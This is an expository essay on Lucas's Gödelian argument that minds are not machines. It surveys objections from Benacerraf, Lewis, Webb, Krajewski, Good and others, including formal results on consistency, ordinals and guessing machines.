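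This seems too strong. Krajewski points out that mathematics kept working smoothly in its normal applications when the paradoxes of set theory appeared, and he compares a hidden inconsistency to a bug in a large computer program. A person whose reasoning contained such an inconsistency could still argue well about most subjects, including the brain. Krajewski agrees with Lucas that it is very implausible that we are hopelessly inconsistent, but the mechanist doesn't have to say that we are. Even if S is consistent, Lucas's argument fails if he has no way of knowing that it is.

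### The question put to the mechanist

Lucas prefers to get the premise from his opponent. A mechanist who says that S is equivalent to a mind must think that S is consistent, so Lucas can ask him to say so. In *Satan stultified* he reduces this to asking the mechanist, rather than the machine, whether S proves its own Gödel sentence.

- If the answer is yes, S is inconsistent and is no model of a mind.
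- If the answer is no, there is a sentence that S does not prove. S is therefore consistent, its Gödel sentence is true, and Lucas can assert it although S cannot prove it.

Benacerraf had cast the mechanist as Satan, and Lucas says that even Satan could not give an answer that would save mechanism.

The dilemma is valid, provided the mechanist's answer is correct. But G is true exactly when S does not prove it, so a mechanist who correctly answers "no" has told Lucas that G is true and that S is consistent. In the example above, he would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture before answering.

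Lucas says that pleading ignorance does not help the mechanist, because either S proves G or it does not, and if it does not, Lucas can produce G as true. Putnam objected to this step. Even if S does not prove G, it does not follow that Lucas can tell that it doesn't. And if Lucas may accept on the mechanist's word that S does not prove G, it seems fair to give the machine the same information as input, and it can then derive G too.

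Lucas also says that a mechanist who cannot say whether the machine is consistent has not done his homework. This standard is too strict for someone whose evidence is scientific. A neuroscientist might have good evidence that a program matches how a person reasons, and therefore think the program is probably consistent, without being able to certify it.

### Wang's objection

The logician Hao Wang objected in 1974 that Lucas asks too much of the mechanist, because no mechanical procedure can decide whether a system is consistent. Krajewski shows that no machine can even list all and only the consistent machines.

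We call a machine consistent if no contradiction follows from what it prints together with the axioms of Robinson arithmetic. No machine can list every consistent machine and no others. Suppose one did. We could then build a machine M that prints the Gödel sentence of each machine on the list. M would print only truths, because the Gödel sentence of a consistent machine is true. M would therefore be consistent and on the list, so it would print its own Gödel sentence, which no consistent machine can do.

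A mechanist who could approve every consistent machine and no inconsistent one could do something no machine can. Krajewski says that if Lucas's argument requires such an opponent, it is circular, because it assumes that a human mind can do something non-mechanical.

Lucas answers that we can sometimes tell whether a system is consistent, even without a general procedure for doing so. A system that proves 0 = 1 is inconsistent, and logicians have proved elementary logic and Peano arithmetic consistent. Only machines seriously proposed as models of the mind need a warrant of consistency. Lucas compares the process to Oxford's two public examinations. A machine fails the first if the mechanist cannot vouch for its consistency, and any machine that passes the first fails the second because it cannot assert its Gödel sentence.

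This is a fair answer to the listing proof, which does not show that any particular machine is beyond our judgement. But if mechanism is true, some machine can prove everything that Lucas can prove. If that machine is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, so Lucas cannot prove it either. He would therefore reject this machine at his first examination for lack of a warrant, even though it is the machine that makes mechanism true.

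### A machine, but not known which

Benacerraf (2003), in *God, the Devil, and Gödel*, a paper first published in 1967, worked out in detail what Gödel's theorems rule out. He writes in the first person and considers a machine W, identified by its program, that meets three conditions:

1. I can prove that W contains basic arithmetic.
2. I can prove that everything W proves follows from things I can prove.
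3. W proves everything that follows from things I can prove.

Benacerraf assumes that whatever I can prove is true. Then everything that follows from what I can prove is consistent, and I have just proved that it is. By condition 2, I can then prove that W is consistent, and condition 1 lets me express this in arithmetic as Con(W). By condition 3, W proves Con(W) too, so W is inconsistent. But everything W proves follows from what I can prove, so W must also be consistent, which is a contradiction.

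The three conditions therefore cannot all hold. Lucas concludes that the third is false. Benacerraf replies that the third might be true and one of the others false. I may then be a Turing machine whose program is so complex that I cannot find out which machine I am. Seeing the program would not help, because I still could not prove both of the first two conditions about it. He concludes that if I am a machine, my nature prevents me from obeying Socrates' injunction to know myself.

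He was cautious even about this result. In an appendix, he derived a contradiction from the assumption that everything I can prove is true, using the sentence "I cannot prove this sentence."

One of Lucas's two replies in *Satan stultified* is that Benacerraf's mechanism is empty. He argues that if someone tells me I am a machine and, when asked which, answers that I am the machine that I am, he has told me nothing. But we often have good reason to believe that something exists without being able to identify it, as when a detective knows that one of six guests stole a necklace but not which one. The claim that I am some Turing machine also has content, since it implies that a computer could do any reasoning I can.

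Lucas's other reply is that the position is ω-inconsistent, which means asserting that some number has a property while having, for each particular number, a proof that it does not. Benacerraf's mechanist says that some program represents me, and Lucas thinks he can show of each program in turn that it does not. This requires him to know that the program meets the first two conditions, which he says he can check once the mechanist names a program. But condition 2 concerns infinitely many theorems, so he cannot establish it by checking them one by one. If one of the programs really is his, his refutation fails for that program because he cannot establish that it meets condition 2.

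William Reinhardt (1985) and Timothy Carlson (2000) obtained formal results on this question using arithmetic extended by a symbol K, for "it is knowable that". Under their axioms for K, whatever is knowable is true, the logical consequences of knowable things are knowable, and if something is knowable, then it is knowable that it is knowable. They also assume that these axioms are knowable.

Reinhardt proved that one cannot know of any particular machine that its output matches what one can know. Suppose it is knowable that machine number e prints exactly those numbers n for which it is knowable that machine n never prints n. If machine e printed e, it would be knowable, and therefore true, that machine e never prints e. So machine e never prints e. This reasoning makes that fact knowable, so machine e prints e, a contradiction.

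The last step requires knowing of a specific machine that it never prints its own number. Someone who knows only that there is some such machine can conclude that it never prints its own number, but he does not thereby learn this about any particular number. Reinhardt conjectured that "I know that I am some machine" is consistent with the axioms, and Carlson proved it. So the position that Lucas called logically untenable is consistent, at least for knowledge that obeys these axioms. According to Krajewski, Koellner has shown in a similar framework that a strict counterpart of Lucas's argument fails.

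### Gödel's own view

In a lecture on 26 December 1951, not published until 1995, Gödel drew a weaker conclusion from his theorems than Lucas later did. He said that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", or there are absolutely unsolvable Diophantine problems. Diophantine problems are questions about whether certain equations have whole-number solutions, and one is absolutely unsolvable if no proof the human mind could conceive would settle it. Gödel allowed that both alternatives might be true.

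The reasoning is similar to Benacerraf's. Suppose a machine prints exactly the arithmetical sentences people can prove, and that all of them are true. Then the machine's Gödel sentence is true, but people cannot prove it. That sentence can be rewritten as the claim that a particular equation has no solutions, so there is an equation that has no solutions but that nobody can ever prove has none.

In 1972 Gödel told Wang that nothing proved so far ruled out a theorem-proving machine equivalent to mathematical intuition. He said people might even discover such a machine empirically, but they could not prove that it was equivalent, or even that it produced only correct theorems of elementary number theory.

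Lucas counts Gödel as an ally, and Gödel did believe that the mind is not a machine. But Gödel reached that view by rejecting the second alternative in his disjunction, because he was convinced that there are no mathematical problems the human mind can never solve. Krajewski stresses that this conviction was independent of Gödel's theorem. Anyone who shares it can infer from the disjunction that mechanism is false, without knowing whether any particular machine is consistent.

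## Whether a machine could give the same reply

Suppose Lucas does know that the mechanist's machine is consistent. He then replies by asserting the machine's Gödel sentence, which he can construct by following Gödel's explicit procedure. In 1961 Lucas anticipated the objection that one could program a machine to follow the same procedure. He called the component that would do this a "Goedelizing operator" and argued that the mechanist's claim would still fail even with this addition.

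### Adding the missing sentences

Write G(S) for the Gödel sentence of a system S, and let S₀ be Peano arithmetic, assumed to be sound. The mechanist adds the missing sentence to S₀, then the sentence missing from the result, and so on:

S₁ = S₀ + G(S₀)

S₂ = S₁ + G(S₁)

S₃ = S₂ + G(S₂)

Each of these systems is sound. If all the axioms of one system are true, that system is consistent, so its Gödel sentence is true, and so are all the axioms of the next system. Assuming only that S₀ is consistent would not be enough. In *Human and Machine Logic*, first published in 1967, Good (2003) wrongly states that adding its Gödel sentence to a consistent system always gives a consistent system. The system T described earlier is consistent but proves the negation of its own Gödel sentence, so T + G(T) is inconsistent.

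The mechanist can also add all the sentences at once. Call the resulting system U:

U = S₀ + G(S₀) + G(S₁) + G(S₂) + …

U has infinitely many new axioms, but a short program can list them, so U is still a formal system. All its axioms are true, so it is consistent. Gödel's theorem therefore applies to U and gives a true sentence, G(U), that U does not prove. G(U) cannot be one of the added sentences, since U proves all of those.

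For each number n, U proves that Sₙ is consistent, because this follows from G(Sₙ). Any contradiction in U would have a finite proof, which could use only finitely many of the new axioms, so it would already arise in some Sₙ. G(U) therefore amounts to the statement that Sₙ is consistent for every n. U can prove each case separately but not the general statement.

Lucas answers that a machine with the operator is a different machine, with its own Gödel sentence. Even an infinite set of added axioms must come from some finite rule, and a mind can take that rule into account. He is right that no machine of this kind is complete. But Good pointed out that a second computer, programmed to write down the Gödel sentence of any system it is given, could do the human's job in the contest. Lucas replied that the second computer is not the one that was supposed to match the human. That is correct under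 the rules of Lucas's contest, but it doesn't settle whether the machine that is supposed to match the human could give the same reply when challenged.

### Guessing by rule

Hartley Rogers's guessing machine could adopt Gödel sentences as conjectures. Lucas replied that every machine must proceed either at random or by definite rules. In his view, nobody can outsmart a machine that guesses at random, but it would be a poor imitation of intelligence. If the machine follows rules, he said, Gödel's method applies to it.

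As explained earlier, the second half of this reply overlooks machines that withdraw some of their guesses. One such machine deals with sentences of the form "every number has property P", where a computer can check P for any given number. It asserts each sentence straight away and then keeps checking numbers. If it finds a counterexample, it withdraws the sentence and asserts the negation. In the long run, it keeps exactly the true sentences of this form. Gödel sentences have this form, since each states that no number encodes a proof of a certain sentence. So the machine permanently keeps the Gödel sentence of every consistent system and eventually withdraws that of every inconsistent one.

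This machine follows definite rules, yet there is no Gödel sentence that Lucas would get right and the machine would get permanently wrong. This is consistent with Gödel's theorem because no machine can list exactly the sentences that this one never withdraws. The machine is a bad model of a mathematician, since it asserts Goldbach's conjecture merely because it has not found a counterexample, but that is not Lucas's objection.

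In 1996 Lucas argued that minds have a third option besides rules and randomness. Great artists such as Titian and Bach develop a style and then depart from it in ways that the style did not require but that we later recognise as right. Similarly, the rules of Peano arithmetic allow one to add either its Gödel sentence or the negation, but only the Gödel sentence is the reasonable choice. The existing rules do not require that choice, but other rules could still produce it. The machine that built S₁ from S₀ made the reasonable choice by following a program.

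### Counting past infinity

Good and Hofstadter treated the repeated addition of Gödel sentences as a contest in naming ordinals. Ordinals extend the counting numbers beyond the finite ones. After 0, 1, 2 and so on comes ω, then ω + 1, ω + 2, and eventually ω + ω. Every ordinal has a next one, and for any set of ordinals there is another that comes after all of them.

The system U corresponds to ω, and U + G(U) to ω + 1. At an ordinal such as ω + ω, which does not come immediately after any other, one takes the union of all the earlier systems. To build the system for an ordinal, a machine needs a finite description of that ordinal. Alonzo Church and Stephen Kleene proved that no mechanical method produces descriptions of all the ordinals a machine could use this way.

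Good concluded that anyone who wants to show that minds surpass machines must appeal to transfinite counting rather than Gödel's theorem. He believed that a sufficiently well-written program could count as far as any human. Hofstadter argued that people, like machines, will eventually run out of descriptions and be unable to go on.

Lucas gave two replies to Hofstadter at Brighton in 1990. The first was that Hofstadter assumes minds have the same limits as machines, which is the point in dispute. The second was that Hofstadter gets the contest wrong. The mechanist has to find new ordinals to build a better machine, while the mind only has to go on to the next ordinal, which Lucas calls "an easy, unproblematic step".

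The step is easy if one knows that the mechanist's system is sound, but checking that a description names an ordinal can require solving a difficult problem. Turing studied these sequences of systems in 1939 and found that every true sentence of the form "every number has property P" becomes provable at some stage. Krajewski notes that the outcome depends on how one describes the ordinals. For example, one can write a description that names ω if Goldbach's conjecture is true and names no ordinal if it is false. A system built from this description proves the conjecture one step later. But to trust the proof, one has to know that the description names an ordinal, which requires already knowing that the conjecture is true.

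Lucas can therefore always write down the next Gödel sentence, but he may be unable to tell whether it is true. By 1996 he had also given the mind the harder task of using ingenuity to invent new names for ordinals, which he said we sometimes run out of, and he said we can be confident of succeeding. The Church–Kleene theorem does not show that this confidence is misplaced, but it does not support it either. Krajewski quotes the logician Stewart Shapiro's conclusion that the transfinite sequences support neither mechanism nor Lucas.

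### Lewis's objections

The philosopher David Lewis, in *Lucas against Mechanism* (1969), thought that Lucas's critics had missed something true in his argument. He reconstructed it as a defence of a rule of inference that lets one infer, from any set of sentences that a machine prints, the sentence expressing that set's consistency. The rule never leads from truths to a falsehood, because a set of truths is always consistent. "Lucas arithmetic" is Lewis's name for everything that follows from the Peano axioms by ordinary logic and this rule.

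No machine prints exactly the theorems of Lucas arithmetic. If one did, the rule would make the consistency sentence for its output another theorem. The machine would then prove its own consistency, so its output would be inconsistent. That is impossible, because all the theorems of Lucas arithmetic are true. So if Lucas could produce all of Lucas arithmetic, he would not be a machine.

Lewis saw no reason to believe that Lucas can recognise every theorem of Lucas arithmetic. Its rule of inference may need infinitely many premises, so some proofs are infinitely long. Even a finite proof may be impossible to check mechanically, because one has to know that the premises are the machine's entire output. For any computer program, one can build a machine that prints 0 = 0 and then also prints 1 = 1 if the program ever stops. Its entire output is 0 = 0 exactly when the program runs for ever. A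 general method of checking proofs in Lucas arithmetic would therefore decide whether any given program stops, and Turing proved that no machine can decide this. Lewis concluded that Lucas may be entitled to go beyond Peano arithmetic and still be a machine that recognises only part of Lucas arithmetic.

Lucas answered in 1970 that he needs only one theorem of Lucas arithmetic, provided he can see it to be true and the machine cannot produce it.

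One theorem would be enough, but it has to be the sentence expressing the consistency of Lucas's output. Suppose that Lucas is a machine and that everything he produces belongs to Lucas arithmetic. By Lewis's rule, this sentence also belongs to Lucas arithmetic, but it is one of the theorems Lucas cannot recognise. His reply therefore reduces the number of theorems he has to verify without making it easier to verify the one he needs.

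Lewis returned to the argument ten years later in *Lucas Against Mechanism II* (1979). He observed that if the mechanist has to move first, what Lucas says depends on which machine the mechanist accuses him of being. When accused of being machine M, Lucas asserts his usual arithmetic plus a Gödel sentence for M. But a machine can respond to accusations too, so M has an ordinary output and a possibly larger output when accused of being M. Lucas's Gödel sentence might express the consistency of either output.

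- If it expresses the consistency of M's ordinary output, Lucas has good reason to believe that the sentence is true if he is M. But M can print it without contradiction when accused. For example, a machine might normally print the theorems of Peano arithmetic and, when accused of being itself, add the sentence that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Everything it prints would still be true.
- If it expresses the consistency of M's output when accused, that output includes the sentence itself. Lucas then cannot argue that the sentence is true without assuming its truth. If he is M, the sentence is false, because his output includes an assertion of its own consistency and is therefore inconsistent.

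Either way, Lucas has not refuted the accusation. Lewis says that, for all we know, Lucas may be a machine of either sort. The first example is especially damaging because this machine responds to a true accusation just as Lucas does, and its answer is correct. In *Lucas Against Mechanism II: A Rejoinder* (1984), Lucas maintained that he can in principle calculate a Gödel sentence for any given machine. But Lewis had already granted him unlimited powers of calculation, and objected instead that Lucas had not said which output the sentence is about.

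### Webb's dilemma

In a 1980 book, the philosopher Judson Webb put the general difficulty as a dilemma. If Lucas has an effective method of answering every machine, a machine can follow it. If his method is not effective, he cannot be sure it will always work. Webb relied on Church's thesis, the widely accepted principle that a Turing machine can carry out any effective procedure that a person can.

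Webb argued that a machine following Lucas's method could answer each proposed machine in turn and conclude that it was not a machine itself. Since this conclusion would be false, the method is not a reliable way to find out whether one is a machine. Lucas would have to explain why it is reliable when he uses it.

Lucas replied that Webb assumes any informal argument is either formalisable or invalid. He distinguished two meanings of "the Gödelian argument". One is an exactly specified argument against a particular machine, which a computer could carry out. The other is a style of arguing, inspired by Gödel's proof but not completely specified, that an intelligent person can adapt to new cases. Someone who has "got the hang" of it can be reasonably confident of continuing to apply it, even without a rule. Lucas claimed that however much we formalise, we will have left out further valid arguments,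 not that any particular argument is impossible to formalise.

Lucas compared the mechanist to a finitist who rejects mathematical induction. Suppose the finitist accepts that 0 has a property and that n + 1 has it whenever n does. If he denies that some particular number has the property, we can refute him in finitely many steps. We can also see that we will always be able to do this, although the finitist does not accept that every number has the property.

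Lucas is right that people can be justifiably confident in a skill even if they cannot state a rule for it. But in the finitist's case, a single premise guarantees every step. Lucas has no similar guarantee, because he needs to know that each new machine is consistent, and knowing this about one machine does not generally help with the next.

Being unable to state a rule also doesn't show that there isn't one. People speak grammatically without being able to write down the grammar of their language. Krajewski imagines a robot called Luke, the product of many generations of robot evolution, whose mathematical abilities exactly equal Lucas's. Nobody, including Luke, can understand Luke's program. Luke would be as tempted as Lucas to think himself better than any machine or mind he could produce a Gödel sentence for. If having got the hang of the argument feels like anything, it could feel the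 same to Luke.

### Krajewski's inconsistency theorem

Krajewski proves that the effective side of Webb's dilemma has a worse consequence for Lucas. His theorem covers any way of answering machines, whether or not it uses Gödel sentences, that meets four conditions:

1. Each machine the mechanist proposes is equivalent to a Turing machine, and the mechanist can specify one.
2. The anti-mechanist answers every consistent machine.
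3. The answer to a consistent machine is an arithmetical sentence that the machine does not prove.
4. An effective rule, fixed in advance, determines the answer from the machine's specification.

The conditions do not require the answers to be true, and the anti-mechanist may answer inconsistent machines in any way or not at all. Krajewski proves that the set of all the answers is inconsistent.

To prove this, number the Turing machines M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on, and let F(n) be the answer to Mₙ, if there is one. Let A be the set of all the answers, and suppose that A is consistent. By condition 4, a machine can compute and print all the answers. (It works on many values of n in turn, so that it doesn't get stuck on one that has no answer.) This machine is Mₖ for some k. Since Mₖ prints exactly the sentences in A, it is consistent. By condition 2 there is an answer F(k), and by condition 3 Mₖ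 does not print it. But F(k) is in A, so Mₖ does print it. This is a contradiction, so A is inconsistent.

Lucas answers a machine by asserting its Gödel sentence. Any effective rule for answering all the consistent machines this way also answers some inconsistent ones, because no machine can list exactly the consistent machines. An inconsistent system proves its own Gödel sentence, which is therefore false. Elementary arithmetic can check the proof and so refute the sentence. If Lucas asserts even one such sentence, he contradicts the arithmetic he accepts.

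Lucas would reject condition 4. He says he improvises when the standard method no longer works, and he answers only machines whose consistency the mechanist has vouched for. Krajewski calls both moves circular. If Lucas's way of answering is not effective, he is claiming the non-mechanical ability he set out to prove. Relying on the mechanist's word is circular for the reason given earlier. Krajewski adds that condition 4 fits what Lucas does, since constructing a Gödel sentence is a definite mathematical step.

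Krajewski acknowledges that the theorem does not show that Lucas is a machine. Someone who already believes that minds are not machines can accept the theorem and say that no effective rule captures what minds do because minds are not machines. The theorem also does not show that Lucas contradicts himself if he answers only a few machines, all of them consistent, but in that case he has refuted only the claim that he is one of those machines.

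Krajewski goes too far in saying that anyone who drops condition 4 assumes a non-mechanical ability. The guessing machine described above, which withdraws a sentence when it finds a counterexample, can answer every machine with that machine's Gödel sentence. The answers it never withdraws are all true, and they include a correct answer to every consistent machine. No effective rule picks out these final answers in advance, so they do not meet condition 4, even though a mechanical process produces them. Lucas could therefore drop the condition without circularity by allowing himself to take answers back, but a machine can do the same.

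### The disagreement among the critics

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the argument as still very controversial, and some philosophers have defended versions of it. Crispin Wright argued in 1995 that an intuitionist, who holds that mathematical truth consists in provability, can overcome the worry about consistency. Mathematical logicians are mostly unsympathetic to the argument. Rucker (2020), in *A Note on the Lucas Argument*, calls it fallacious and "a thoroughly dead horse", then argues against it again.

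Lucas said in 1990 that he was increasingly persuaded that he had not been entirely wrong, because his critics disagreed so widely about where he had failed. Each critic objected to a different point and accepted the points that the others objected to.

Some critics say that we may be consistent machines but unable to know it, while others say that we may be inconsistent machines. Krajewski admits that this is perplexing, since we cannot be both. But a critic does not have to choose between these possibilities, because Lucas has to rule out both. If the mind is a consistent machine, it cannot prove its own Gödel sentence, and if it is an inconsistent one, Gödel's theorem does not stop it from asserting that sentence.
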